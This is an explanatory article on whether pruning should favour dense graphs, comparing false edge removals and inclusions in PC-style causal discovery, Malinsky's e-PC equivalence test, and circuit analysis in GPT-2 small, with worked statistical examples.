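# Should circuit pruning in neural networks prefer dense graphs? False removal and false inclusion of edges in causal discovery and mechanistic interpretability

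## Causal graphs, circuits and the two ways to get an edge wrong

Causal discovery is a branch of statistics and computer science that infers from data which variables in a system influence which others. It produces a graph with a node for each variable and an edge (an arrow) from each cause to whatever it directly affects. Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts. It often produces graphs too, with parts of the network as nodes and the signals passing between them as edges. Procedures in both fields often start from a dense graph, one with almost every possible edge, and delete the edges that seem not to matter.

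Pruning a graph can go wrong in two ways. A false removal deletes an edge that carries causal influence, and a false inclusion keeps an edge that carries none, or none that matters. Deleting edges more readily tends to produce more false removals and fewer false inclusions, so anyone who prunes a graph has to decide which error to risk. In causal discovery, there is an argument for risking false inclusions, and so for denser graphs, when the graph will later be used to estimate the size of an effect. It is less clear whether that argument applies to a graph meant to explain a neural network.

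### Edges between measured variables

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains causal graphs with a gas grill. Seven variables describe the grill, and three equations tie them together:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

An arrow runs from each variable on the right of an equation to the variable on its left, which makes six arrows. There is no arrow from the knob to the meat, because turning the knob changes how the meat cooks only through the gas level and the flame. If someone poured kerosene into the grill and lit it with a match, so that the flame stayed low whatever the gas level, the knob would no longer affect the meat. Setting one variable from outside in this way, while leaving the rest of the system alone, is called an intervention.

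A missing arrow is therefore also a claim that neither variable in the pair directly influences the other. The seven variables form 21 pairs, and 15 of them have no arrow.

Zhang and Spirtes, in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, state the condition for an arrow exactly. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen list of variables, if changing X alone can change the probability of Y while interventions hold everything else on the list fixed. In symbols, some pair of settings $x_1$ and $x_2$ for X, together with some setting $s$ for all the remaining variables S, must give

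$$P(Y \mid \text{do}(X = x_1, S = s)) \neq P(Y \mid \text{do}(X = x_2, S = s))$$

The "do" marks values set by an intervention. The condition needs to hold for only one setting $s$. For example, the gas level has no effect on the flame while the igniter is off, but the graph still needs an arrow from the gas level to the flame because the gas level matters once someone presses the igniter. The condition also depends on which variables are on the list. If we remove the gas level, the knob gets an arrow directly to the flame.

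An edge is thus a prediction about an experiment. If researchers hold everything else fixed and force the cause to vary, the effect will vary with it, but if they force the effect to vary, the cause will not change (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019, *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*). That experiment is often too expensive or impossible to run, so researchers have to infer the edges from correlations in observational data.

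### Edges inside a network

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector of numbers, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and outputs a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Each layer has two main kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer transforms the vector at each position separately. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the MLP layer's other common name, feed-forward network.

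Each component adds its output to the residual stream, a running total that starts with the original token vectors and supplies the input to every later layer. The heads within a layer run in parallel and add their results independently. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. A component in layer 1 can therefore affect a component in layer 12 directly, without anything in between passing the signal on.

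This makes the computational graph, the graph of everything the network computes, very dense. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) use the input, the output, attention heads and MLP layers as nodes, and draw an edge wherever one node's output forms part of another's input. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads followed by an MLP layer. Including the input and output, that gives 158 nodes and 11,611 edges, and the only pairs without an edge are heads in the same layer. Each head has three separate inputs (its query, key and value), and counting edges to each of them separately raises the total to 32,491.

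In causal discovery, the true graph is unknown. Researchers studying a neural network already know its wiring, but want to find out which of its many edges matter for a particular behaviour. A circuit is a subgraph of the computational graph that they propose is responsible for that behaviour.

Indirect object identification is a much-studied behaviour. After the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated such sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 examples, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time, though the model might have ranked another word above both names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses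 the task as a benchmark, reports roughly 80% accuracy for GPT-2 small.

Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others use this to turn attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

Researchers test whether an edge matters by ablating it, which means replacing the signal on it with an uninformative value and checking how the output changes. They need a replacement value because the receiving component must have some input. The simplest choice is zero. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on the signal's usual average, so they used averages instead. They took these averages over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", which keep the grammar but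 don't indicate who should get the drink. A third option is the value that the same component produces on one altered input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an argument for this option, that zeros and averages both push the network too far from any state it could actually reach.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six decisions that go into an ablation experiment, including the replacement value and the token positions, and argues that published evaluations of circuits are sensitive to all six. An edge can therefore look important under one kind of ablation and unimportant under another.

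The direction of patching is also on that list. In noising, the experimenter runs the model on the normal sentence and inserts signals from the altered one to see what breaks. In denoising, the experimenter runs the model on the altered sentence and inserts signals from the normal one to see what is restored. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that the two are not symmetric, since noising shows whether a signal was necessary for the behaviour and denoising shows whether it was sufficient to restore it.

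### Counting the errors

Suppose the true graph over six variables has 10 edges. The variables form 15 pairs, so 5 pairs have no edge. A procedure keeps 8 edges, of which 7 are real.

| | Real edge | No real edge |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 7 | 1 (false inclusion) |
| Deleted | 3 (false removals) | 4 |

Precision is the share of kept edges that are real, here 7/8 = 0.875. Recall is the share of real edges that were kept, here 7/10 = 0.70. False inclusions lower precision and false removals lower recall. It is easy to get a perfect score on either measure alone. Keeping all 15 edges gives a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.67, and keeping only the most obvious edge will probably give a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.10. A graph with a recall of 1 is called a supergraph of the true graph because it contains every true edge and possibly more.

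Before counting false inclusions and false removals in a circuit, a researcher has to choose a tolerance, δ, below which an edge's effect is treated as absent. This is necessary because ablating an edge usually changes the output at least a little. Suppose ablating an edge lowers the logit difference from 3.56 to 3.54. Keeping that edge is a false inclusion if δ is 0.05, but deleting it is a false removal if δ is 0.01.

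### Which error a test limits

Decisions about edges often rest on a statistical test of a null hypothesis, a claim that the researcher rejects only when the data would be very unlikely if it were true. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type I error, and failing to reject a false one is a Type II error. By convention, researchers limit the probability of a Type I error to 5%. They set no such limit on Type II errors, whose frequency depends on the test's power, the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when an effect of a given size exists.

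The usual test for an edge starts from the null hypothesis of no influence and keeps the edge only if it rejects that hypothesis. A Type I error is therefore a false inclusion, and a Type II error is a false removal. If we test each pair of the six variables from the earlier example once, at a 5% significance level and with 70% power for every real edge, we expect 0.25 false inclusions among the 5 empty pairs and 3 false removals among the 10 real edges.

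An equivalence test instead takes as its null hypothesis that the influence is at least as large as δ. The procedure then deletes an edge only if it can reject that hypothesis, so a Type I error is a false removal, and the 5% limit applies to edges whose true strength is δ or more. The test does not limit how often negligible edges stay in the graph.

The two tests can disagree about the same data. Suppose an edge has an estimated strength of 0.05, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the estimate) of 0.10, and δ is 0.10. The estimate is half a standard error above zero, too close to reject "no influence", so the usual test deletes the edge. It is also half a standard error below δ, too close to reject "substantial influence", so the equivalence test keeps the edge. With more data, the standard error might fall to 0.02 while the estimate stays at 0.05. The estimate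 is then two and a half standard errors from both zero and δ, so the usual test keeps the edge as a small but detectable influence, and the equivalence test removes it as negligible. An equivalence test therefore favours dense graphs when data are scarce, but not necessarily when they are plentiful.

Tests on circuits can also require evidence for removing an edge rather than for keeping it. Shi and colleagues use a test whose null hypothesis is, roughly, that removing an edge changes the circuit's score more than removing a randomly added edge usually does. Rejecting this hypothesis means that the edge is unnecessary. They also divide the permitted error rate by the number of edges they test, because a 5% limit applied separately to all 11,611 edges of GPT-2 small would allow up to about 580 Type I errors on average.

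### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

Both fields use the word "faithfulness", for quite different things.

In causal discovery, the faithfulness assumption is that no real influence is hidden by an exact cancellation or a coincidence. Zhang and Spirtes discuss a well-known case in which it fails. Birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis by promoting a blood-clotting chemical, but they also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which itself raises the risk. If the first effect adds two cases per 10,000 women and the second prevents two, women on the pill get thrombosis exactly as often as other women, so pill use and thrombosis are not associated in the data. If researchers have recorded only pill use, pregnancy and thrombosis, the effect through the clotting chemical appears in the true graph as a direct arrow from the pill to thrombosis. A procedure that relies on faithfulness will delete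 that arrow, and no amount of further data of the same kind will restore it.

How often this happens is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof that, in linear models, the parameter values that violate the assumption have measure zero, so strengths picked at random from a continuous range would almost never cancel exactly. *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters* argues that evolution does not set these strengths at random. For example, sea slugs in estuaries survive because several mechanisms keep their internal salt level steady as the salt level of the water changes. The two levels then look unrelated even though one affects the other.

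Circuit faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone, with everything else ablated, reproduces the full model's output. Wang and colleagues found that their 26-head circuit's average logit difference on the naming task was 0.46 away from the full model's 3.56. That gap is 13%, so they calculate that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

They paired this score with two further criteria. Completeness requires that the circuit contain all the components that contribute to the behaviour, including redundant ones, so a false removal violates it. Minimality requires that the circuit contain no component that could be removed without making it worse, so a false inclusion violates it. A good faithfulness score guarantees neither. If one head raises the logit for "Mary" and another lowers it by exactly the same amount, a circuit that leaves out both could reproduce the model's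 output perfectly but would be incomplete, because both heads act on that output.

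## How causal discovery removes edges, and how reversing the test keeps more of them

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, is one of the most popular methods of causal discovery. It infers a graph from the independences it finds in observational data. Two variables X and Y are independent given a third variable Z if learning X gives no further information about Y once we know Z. On the gas grill, for example, the knob and the flame are associated, but among grills with the same gas level, the knob's position gives no further information about the flame.

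If two variables have no edge between them in the true graph, conditioning on some set of other variables will make them independent. If they do have an edge, the faithfulness assumption implies that no set will. PC therefore searches for such a set for each pair and deletes the pair's edge if it finds one. PC also assumes that researchers have measured every common cause of the variables in the graph.

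### The edge-removal stage

Colombo and Maathuis (2014), in *Order-Independent Constraint-Based Causal Structure Learning*, describe this stage as a loop:

1. Draw an edge, without an arrowhead, between every pair of variables.
2. Test every pair for independence without taking any other variable into account. Delete the edge if the test does not reject independence.
3. For each remaining edge, repeat the test given each single variable that is still connected to one of its ends. Delete the edge as soon as one test fails to reject independence.
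4. Do the same with sets of two variables, then three, and so on, until no variable has enough neighbours left to form a larger set.

PC needs to condition only on neighbours because two unconnected variables are always independent given the direct causes of one of them. Those direct causes are among its neighbours, as long as PC has not already deleted a real edge. PC later adds arrowheads using a record of which set separated each pair, so a false removal can also make arrows elsewhere point the wrong way.

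For data that are roughly normally distributed, the usual measure of dependence is the partial correlation $\rho_{ij\cdot S}$. This is the correlation between variables i and j that remains after subtracting whatever the variables in the set S can predict about each of them with a linear formula. In normally distributed data, it is zero exactly when i and j are independent given S. The standard test transforms the estimate $\hat\rho$ from the data as follows:

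$$z(\hat\rho) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\hat\rho}{1-\hat\rho}$$

This is Fisher's z-transform. With n observations and |S| variables in the conditioning set, $\sqrt{n-|S|-3}\,\big(z(\hat\rho)-z(\rho)\big)$ approximately follows a standard normal distribution, whatever the true value $\rho$. At the 5% level, PC keeps an edge if $\sqrt{n-|S|-3}\,|z(\hat\rho)|$ is above 1.96 and deletes it otherwise. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) reports that most software for continuous data uses this test by default.

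### Why real edges are easy to lose

A test can fail to reject independence because the two variables are independent or because the sample is too small to detect their dependence. PC deletes the edge in either case. Malinsky (2024), in *A cautious approach to constraint-based causal model selection*, calls this "accepting the null" and points out that PC does it repeatedly, in tests that may have low power.

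Repeated testing matters because PC deletes an edge after a single failed test. If a real edge had a 95% chance of passing each test, and the tests were independent, it would survive 20 tests only 36% of the time. In practice the tests reuse the same data, so their results are correlated and the loss is smaller, but it still grows with the number of tests. With 10 variables, each pair has 8 others that could go into the conditioning set, which makes 256 possible sets. Repeated testing also helps remove false edges between unrelated variables, because PC has many chances to delete each edge and only has to succeed once.

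This explains a pattern that Malinsky describes in simulation studies. With a suitable significance level, fewer than 10% of the edges that PC keeps are false inclusions, but high recall is hard to achieve. Researchers often lower recall further by choosing levels such as 0.01 or 0.001, because PC then needs stronger evidence to keep an edge. Colombo and Maathuis warn against reading the level as an error rate for the whole graph. Because PC performs so many tests, they treat the level as a tuning parameter, and smaller values tend to give sparser graphs.

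Larger conditioning sets can also weaken each test. Averin and colleagues report that power falls sharply as the set grows, since the test statistic scales with $\sqrt{n-|S|-3}$, where $n$ is the number of observations and $|S|$ is the number of variables in the set. The loss depends on the sample size. With 400 observations, going from no variables to eight lowers the square root only from 19.9 to 19.7. With 30 observations, going from none to 20 lowers it from 5.2 to 2.6, so an association has to be about twice as strong to be equally detectable. With categorical data, the problem starts at smaller set sizes, because ten yes-or-no variables divide a sample into 1,024 groups, most of which will be empty or nearly empty in a study of ordinary size.

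A false removal can also cause a false inclusion. When PC deletes a real edge, each of its ends loses a neighbour, so PC stops using that neighbour in some later tests. If PC needed that neighbour to make another pair look independent, it may keep an edge that it should have deleted. Because each deletion can change which later tests PC runs, the order of the tests affects the result. Colombo and Maathuis ran PC on the activity of 5,361 yeast genes in 63 samples, using 25 random orderings of the genes. Each run gave about 5,000 edges, of which about 1,500 appeared in every run and about 2,000 appeared in half of the runs or fewer. Their modified version, PC-stable, updates the lists of neighbours only after finishing all tests with sets of a given size, so the order no longer affects which edges it deletes.

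### Controlling false inclusions

Much of the statistical work on this problem has focused on edges that a procedure wrongly keeps. In *Multiple Testing and Error Control in Gaussian Graphical Model Selection*, Drton and Perlman (2007) test each pair of variables once, conditioning on a set fixed in advance, instead of searching through many sets as PC does. In an undirected graph, for example, this set is all the other variables. They then adjust the tests for the number of pairs, which limits the rate of false inclusions across the whole graph. They accept that sequential methods like PC may have greater power to find the true graph, but say that how the level of the individual tests relates to the overall error is "generally not clear".

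Strobl, Spirtes and Visweswaran (2016), in *Estimating and Controlling the False Discovery Rate of the PC Algorithm*, try to supply that link for PC. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false inclusions among the edges that a procedure keeps, or one minus the expected precision. They build on methods that first give each surviving edge a p-value, the probability of seeing evidence at least this strong for the edge if it did not exist. As an edge survives only by passing every test, its p-value is the largest one from any of those tests. For m possible edges, of which R have p-values at or below a cutoff α, a conservative estimate of the false discovery rate is

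$$\widehat{\mathrm{FDR}}(\alpha) = \frac{m\,\alpha\,\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{1}{i}}{\max(R,1)}$$

With 10 variables there are 45 possible edges, and the sum is about 4.4. If 20 edges have p-values of 0.01 or less, the estimate at that cutoff is 45 × 0.01 × 4.4 / 20, or about 10%. The researcher chooses the largest cutoff that keeps the estimate below a limit and drops every edge with a higher p-value.

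This correction can delete more edges, but it cannot restore an edge that PC has already deleted. The earlier methods also had a proven guarantee only if PC never deleted a real edge by mistake, because a lost neighbour can leave a false edge with a misleadingly small p-value. Strobl and colleagues therefore changed PC to keep the estimates accurate when such mistakes happen. Their method still controls only the rate of false inclusions, which does not count missing edges.

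### Reversing the test

Malinsky argues for the opposite priority when researchers will use the graph to estimate the size of a particular effect, because a missing edge can bias the estimate while an extra one usually costs only some precision. His procedure, e-PC, leaves PC's loop as it is but uses an equivalence test (hence the "e"). For each pair and each set, the hypotheses become

$$H_0: |\rho_{ij\cdot S}| \geq \delta \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_A: |\rho_{ij\cdot S}| < \delta$$

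As in any equivalence test, δ is the tolerance, and an edge stays if the evidence is inconclusive.

A partial correlation can be large in either direction, so rejecting $H_0$ means ruling out both a correlation of δ or more and a correlation of −δ or less. This takes two one-sided tests, and e-PC deletes the edge only if both of them reject:

$$\sqrt{n-|S|-3}\,\big(z(\hat\rho)-z(\delta)\big) \leq \Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$$

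$$\sqrt{n-|S|-3}\,\big(z(\hat\rho)+z(\delta)\big) \geq \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a cutoff on the standard normal distribution, so that for α = 0.05 the right-hand sides are −1.645 and +1.645. Malinsky's paper prints $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ in both lines, which must be a slip. With 400 observations, three variables in the set and a δ of 0.10, the printed version would delete any edge with an estimated partial correlation between −0.18 and 0.02. It would therefore delete fairly strong negative dependences while keeping weak positive ones. The corrected pair treats both directions alike, and reduces to a single condition for deleting an edge:

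$$|z(\hat\rho)| \leq z(\delta) - \frac{1.645}{\sqrt{n-|S|-3}}$$

In the same example, the reversed test deletes an edge only if its estimated partial correlation is within about 0.017 of zero. The usual 5% test deletes it if the estimate is within about 0.098 of zero. The chance that one test deletes an edge then depends on the edge's true partial correlation:

| True partial correlation | Usual test, 5% level | Reversed test, δ = 0.10 |
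|---|---|---|
| 0 (no edge) | 95% | 27% |
| 0.08 | 64% | 8% |
| 0.10 | 49% | 4% |
| 0.15 | 15% | 0.4% |

The reversed test is much less likely than the usual test to delete a real edge with a partial correlation of 0.08. However, as the first row shows, a single reversed test removes a truly absent edge only about a quarter of the time. The edge at 0.08 has no guarantee of protection because it is below the tolerance δ. It usually survives because there is too little data to show that the dependence is that small. If the sample grew to 4,000 and δ stayed at 0.10, the reversed test would delete the edge 36% of the time, while the usual test would delete it about 0.1% of the time.

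In any one test, both rules compare the same estimate with a cutoff, so the usual test always makes the same decisions as the reversed one at some significance level. In the example above, that level is 73% instead of 5%. Malinsky reports that running ordinary PC at levels of 0.8 or higher gave results similar on average to those of e-PC with a low δ. His case for the reversal is mainly about how researchers set the cutoff. They can use their knowledge of the subject to decide how weak a dependence must be before they ignore it, but that knowledge doesn't help them choose between significance levels of 0.8 and 0.95. A p-value also depends on both the strength of a dependence and the sample size, so by itself it is a poor guide to strength.

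The same reversal works with other measures of dependence. For data that include yes-or-no variables, Malinsky suggests the log odds ratio, which compares the odds of one outcome across values of the other variable. Unlike a partial correlation, the log odds ratio has no upper limit, so a tolerance of 0.10 would mean something different on that scale.

### Recovering edges in simulated graphs

To compare the two procedures, Malinsky generated very dense random graphs with 10 variables, each connected to seven others on average. He gave each edge a random positive or negative strength, rescaled the strengths, and produced normally distributed data from linear equations. Sample sizes ranged from 200 to 6,800, and both procedures used the PC-stable modification.

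Ordinary PC missed up to 40% of the true edges, even with large samples and significance levels as high as 0.20 or 0.40. This happened because a dense graph contains many routes between any two variables, and their effects can nearly cancel when the test conditions on some of the other variables. PC can remove a true edge if just one of its 256 possible conditioning sets leaves a partial correlation close to zero. The faithfulness assumption rules out exact cancellation, but near-cancellation is common in dense graphs and is hard to tell apart from exact cancellation in a finite sample.

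With a suitable δ, e-PC had much higher recall, even in small samples. In one of Malinsky's examples, with 6,400 observations, 30 of the 45 possible edges were true. Ordinary PC at a significance level of 0.20 returned 19 edges, so it missed at least 11. With δ set to 1.66/√n, e-PC returned 38 edges, so it wrongly connected at least 8 of the 15 pairs that have no true edge.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how the graph is used. The e-PC result rules out direct influence between only seven pairs of variables, so a researcher might learn less about the structure from it than from a graph with 19 mostly correct edges. But its false inclusions do not hide real connections. These simulations also favour e-PC in one respect, because about three quarters of all possible edges are real, and a procedure that leans towards dense graphs therefore has few chances to include a false one. In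 a sparse graph, the same procedure could include many more false edges than true ones.

### What the theorems guarantee

Malinsky proves two results about how e-PC behaves as the sample grows. Both assume faithfulness and normally distributed data. They also assume that every partial correlation in the system, given any conditioning set, is either exactly zero or at least some positive number $\delta_0$ in size.

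His Theorem 2 establishes supergraph consistency. If the researcher chooses a δ no larger than $\delta_0$, and lowers the test level α towards zero at a suitable rate as data accumulate, then the probability that the estimated graph contains every true edge approaches 1. Arrowheads play no part in this result. The proof adds up the chance of a false removal over all the tests that PC might run, and shows that the total shrinks to zero. It uses the level

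$$\alpha_n = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\delta}{2}\right)$$

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. In effect, this deletes an edge when its estimated partial correlation falls below about half of δ. A large sample will rarely give so low an estimate for an edge whose true value is δ or more.

This guarantee is weak on its own, because a procedure that never deleted anything would also satisfy it. It also does not describe the settings in Malinsky's simulations, where α stays at 0.05 and δ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This makes √n times δ constant, so the formula for $\alpha_n$ also gives a constant instead of approaching zero. The chance that a single test deletes a truly absent edge also stays about the same as the sample grows. For a δ of 2/√n, it is about 27% with 400 observations and 28% with 4,000.

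By Theorem 3, for tolerances $\delta < \delta' \le \delta_0$, the probability that the graph from $\delta'$ is a subgraph of the graph from $\delta$ approaches 1 as the sample grows. In a finite sample, however, the larger tolerance can keep an edge that the smaller one removes. The smaller tolerance keeps more neighbours, so there are more sets to test, and one of those extra tests may delete the edge.

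### Choosing the tolerance

Researchers may know enough about their subject to set δ directly. For example, Malinsky describes one field where partial correlations below 0.10 are of no interest and another where values as small as 0.03 matter. Otherwise, he suggests setting δ to C/√n, with C between 1.5 and 2, which worked well in his simulations.

Under the corrected inequalities, e-PC cannot delete any edges for values in the lower part of that range. The right-hand side of the deletion condition is positive only if δ is above about 1.645/√n, so at the 5% level e-PC returns the complete graph for any C below 1.645. The example with 38 edges uses a C of 1.66, which is barely above this minimum. Each test then has only about a 1% chance of deleting a truly absent edge, and e-PC removes such edges only because it tests them many times.

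Malinsky also offers a way to choose δ from the data. The researcher takes a series of increasing tolerances and repeatedly draws subsamples, each containing, for example, 90% of the data. For each neighbouring pair of tolerances, the researcher calculates the share of subsamples in which the graph from the larger tolerance is a subgraph of the graph from the smaller one. By Theorem 3, this should nearly always hold while both tolerances are below $\delta_0$. Once the share falls to 90% or below, the larger tolerance has probably passed $\delta_0$, so the researcher stops and uses the smaller one.

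He tried this on 50 simulated data sets of 500 observations each, with 10 equally spaced tolerances from 0.067 to 0.11, and it selected about 0.077 every time. The selected value depends on the 5% level and the spacing of the grid at least as much as on the strengths of the simulated edges. With 500 observations, no edge can be deleted until δ exceeds about 0.074, so the first two tolerances, 0.067 and 0.072, always give the complete graph. Any graph is a subgraph of the complete graph, so the comparison between 0.077 and the next tolerance was the first that could fail, and it failed in all 50 data sets. With 5,000 observations, the selected values ranged from about 0.024 to 0.029, and the lowest of these is again the first value on the grid that allows any deletion.

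### Why e-PC still missed a fifth of the edges

With 500 observations, e-PC produced graphs with 31.4 edges on average, compared with 35 in the true graphs, and recall was about 79%. That is roughly 28 true edges kept, 7 false removals and 4 false inclusions per graph. Although e-PC is designed to avoid false removals, it made more of them than false inclusions. However, the true graphs had 35 edges that could be falsely removed and only about 10 unconnected pairs where an edge could be falsely included.

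Reversing the test makes each deletion harder, but a single rejection of $H_0$ still removes an edge permanently. The 5% limit applies to each test separately, so the risk grows with the number of tests. If an edge's partial correlation is exactly 0.077 whichever conditioning set is used, each test has about a 1.4% chance of deleting it, well within the limit. Over 20 independent tests, its chance of deletion would be about 24%.

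Because e-PC is slow to delete false edges, it also runs more tests. Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues (2025) prove in *From Guess2Graph* that true edges are easier to keep when the variables at their ends have fewer neighbours, because PC then has fewer conditioning sets to try. Deleting false edges early therefore protects the true ones. The false edges that e-PC keeps give it more sets to try, and each extra set is another chance to delete a true edge.

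The limit does not cover some real edges. An edge may have a partial correlation of 0.3 given one set of variables and 0.02 given another, where other routes nearly cancel it. For the second set, $H_0$ is false, so the test correctly rejects it but falsely removes the edge. The theorems exclude this case by assuming that every non-zero partial correlation is at least $\delta_0$, but with 500 observations nothing ensures that a δ of 0.077 is below $\delta_0$. A larger sample allows a smaller δ, but recall improves slowly, rising only to about 86% with 5,000 observations.

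A researcher could limit the error rate for the whole graph by dividing the 5% among all the possible tests. Ten variables have 45 pairs, each with 256 possible conditioning sets, which makes 11,520 tests. Each test would then require such strong evidence that 500 observations could not justify deleting any edge unless δ were above about 0.20. That is twice the value Malinsky gives as an example of a dependence too weak to be of interest.

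## Why an extra edge is safer than a missing one when estimating an effect

Malinsky designed e-PC for researchers who will use the graph in a later calculation. An epidemiologist might want to know how much an exposure A changes an outcome Y, for example, using data from people whose exposure nobody controlled. The graph helps to choose an adjustment set, the variables that the calculation must hold fixed to avoid bias. Malinsky's argument for preferring extra edges in this situation has four premises and a conclusion:

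1. The graph is an input to a later estimate of an effect.
2. A missing edge is an assumption that two variables are independent, at least once certain other variables are held fixed.
3. If that assumption is false, the researcher may leave a necessary variable out of the adjustment set, which biases the estimate.
4. An extra edge adds no false assumption, because the influence along it may turn out to be zero. It only makes the estimate less precise.
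5. The procedure that selects the graph should therefore limit false removals, even if it makes more false inclusions.

The conclusion also depends on bias being worse than imprecision. One reason to think so is that a larger sample reduces imprecision but not bias. Another is that a confidence interval reflects imprecision but gives no sign of bias.

### What each error costs

In Malinsky's example, two variables, W1 and W2, precede the exposure A and affect the outcome Y. The analyst believes that only W1 also affects A. That would make W1 a confounder, a common cause that makes A and Y associated even if A has no effect on Y. The analyst therefore adjusts for W1 but not W2. If W2 also affects A, the analyst's graph is missing the edge from W2 to A, and the estimate is biased.

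To see the size of the bias, suppose that these equations describe what remains after adjusting for W1:

$$A = 0.5\,W_2 + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = A + 0.8\,W_2 + \text{noise}$$

W2 and the two noise terms are independent and have a variance of 1. The true effect of A on Y is 1, but a regression of Y on A alone gives, on average,

$$1 + 0.8 \times \frac{\text{Cov}(A, W_2)}{\text{Var}(A)} = 1 + 0.8 \times \frac{0.5}{1.25} = 1.32$$

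With 400 observations, a typical 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.21 to 1.43, and more data would only narrow it around the wrong value.

Now suppose that W2 affects A but not Y, and that the graph contains a false edge from W2 to Y. The analyst adjusts for W2 unnecessarily. The estimate is still 1 on average, but its variance is larger. Rutsch, Magliacane and van der Pas (2025), in *Finite sample-optimal adjustment sets in linear Gaussian causal models*, give the large-sample variance for an adjustment set K, before dividing by the sample size, as

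$$\frac{\text{Var}(Y \mid A, K)}{\text{Var}(A \mid K)}$$

This is 1/1.25 = 0.8 without W2 and 1/1 = 1 with it, an increase of 25%. The analyst would need 500 observations with the adjustment to match the precision of 400 without it. Adjusting for W2 discards the variation in A that comes from W2, which leaves less variation for measuring A's effect. If the coefficient of W2 in the equation for A were 3 instead of 0.5, adjusting would make the variance ten times as large. *Efficient adjustment sets for population average treatment effect estimation* (2019) derives a similar increase in variance without assuming linear equations.

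Some false inclusions make the estimate more precise. Suppose W2 affects Y but not A, and the false edge runs from W2 to A. Adjusting for W2 then removes a source of noise in the outcome, and the variance falls from 1.64 to 1. *Graphical Criteria for Efficient Total Effect Estimation via Adjustment* (2019) proves that, in linear models, adding a direct cause of the outcome to a valid adjustment set never increases the large-sample variance if the set remains valid.

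A false removal can also be the better error if the confounding is weak. Rutsch and colleagues compare adjustment sets by mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. For n observations and an adjustment set of |K| variables, their criterion amounts to comparing

$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{Var}(Y \mid A, K)/\text{Var}(A \mid K)}{n - |K| - 3}$$

In the original example, adjusting for W2 gives the lower error with as few as six observations. But if W2's effect on Y were 0.05 instead of 0.8, ignoring W2 would bias the estimate by only 0.02 and would give the lower error up to about 500 observations. At that sample size, a nominal 95% interval that ignored W2 would still contain the true effect about 92% of the time. Malinsky's tolerance δ allows for this kind of case in principle, but the strength of one edge does not determine the bias, which depends on the product of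 W2's effects on A and on Y.

### Why a supergraph gives valid adjustment sets

Malinsky's Theorem 1 supports the claim that extra edges do not cause bias. It concerns directed acyclic graphs (DAGs), in which every edge has a direction and following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Suppose one DAG contains every edge of the true DAG, pointing the same way, and possibly others. By the theorem, any valid adjustment set for the effect of A on Y in the larger graph is also valid in the true graph.

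The proof uses a known test for whether a set Z is valid:

- Z must not contain any variable through which A affects Y, or anything that such a variable affects.
- Z must block every path between A and Y other than the directed paths from A to Y.

A variable on a path is a collider if the path's arrows on both sides point into it. Z blocks the path if it contains a variable on the path that is not a collider, or if the path has a collider and Z contains neither that collider nor anything it affects.

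Deleting the extra edges from the larger graph cannot create new routes from A to Y or new effects of any variable, so Z still meets the first condition. It cannot create new paths either. Each remaining path keeps the same arrows, and its colliders gain no new effects, so whatever blocked the path in the larger graph still blocks it. Z therefore meets both conditions in the true graph.

In *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, Peters and Bühlmann (2013) proved that a DAG gives the correct effect for every pair of variables, for all data distributions compatible with the true DAG, if it contains every edge of the true DAG. If even one edge is missing, at least one effect will be wrong for some of those distributions. One of their examples compares two graphs that score equally on a simple count of wrong edges. There are five variables and 20 possible effects.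 The graph with an added edge gives all 20 correctly, while the graph with a reversed edge gives eight of them incorrectly for many distributions.

### Extra edges can hide the direction of others

Henckel, Würtzen and Weichwald (2024) give an extreme case of this result in *Adjustment Identification Distance*. If no variable affects any other, a complete DAG over ten variables has 45 false edges, yet it gives valid formulas for all 90 effects. However, a complete DAG also fixes the order of the variables. If researchers know the true order, they can avoid bias without deleting any edges by adjusting for everything that comes before the exposure.

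When the order is unknown, extra edges can not only reduce precision but also leave other edges undirected, because PC infers some directions from missing edges. Suppose two variables are each connected to a third but not to each other. If PC separated the pair without conditioning on the third variable, it directs both edges into the third. An extra edge between the pair would remove this evidence. In a complete graph with no known order, PC cannot direct any edge. Henckel and colleagues point out that such a graph does not identify any effects, whereas an empty graph identifies all of them.

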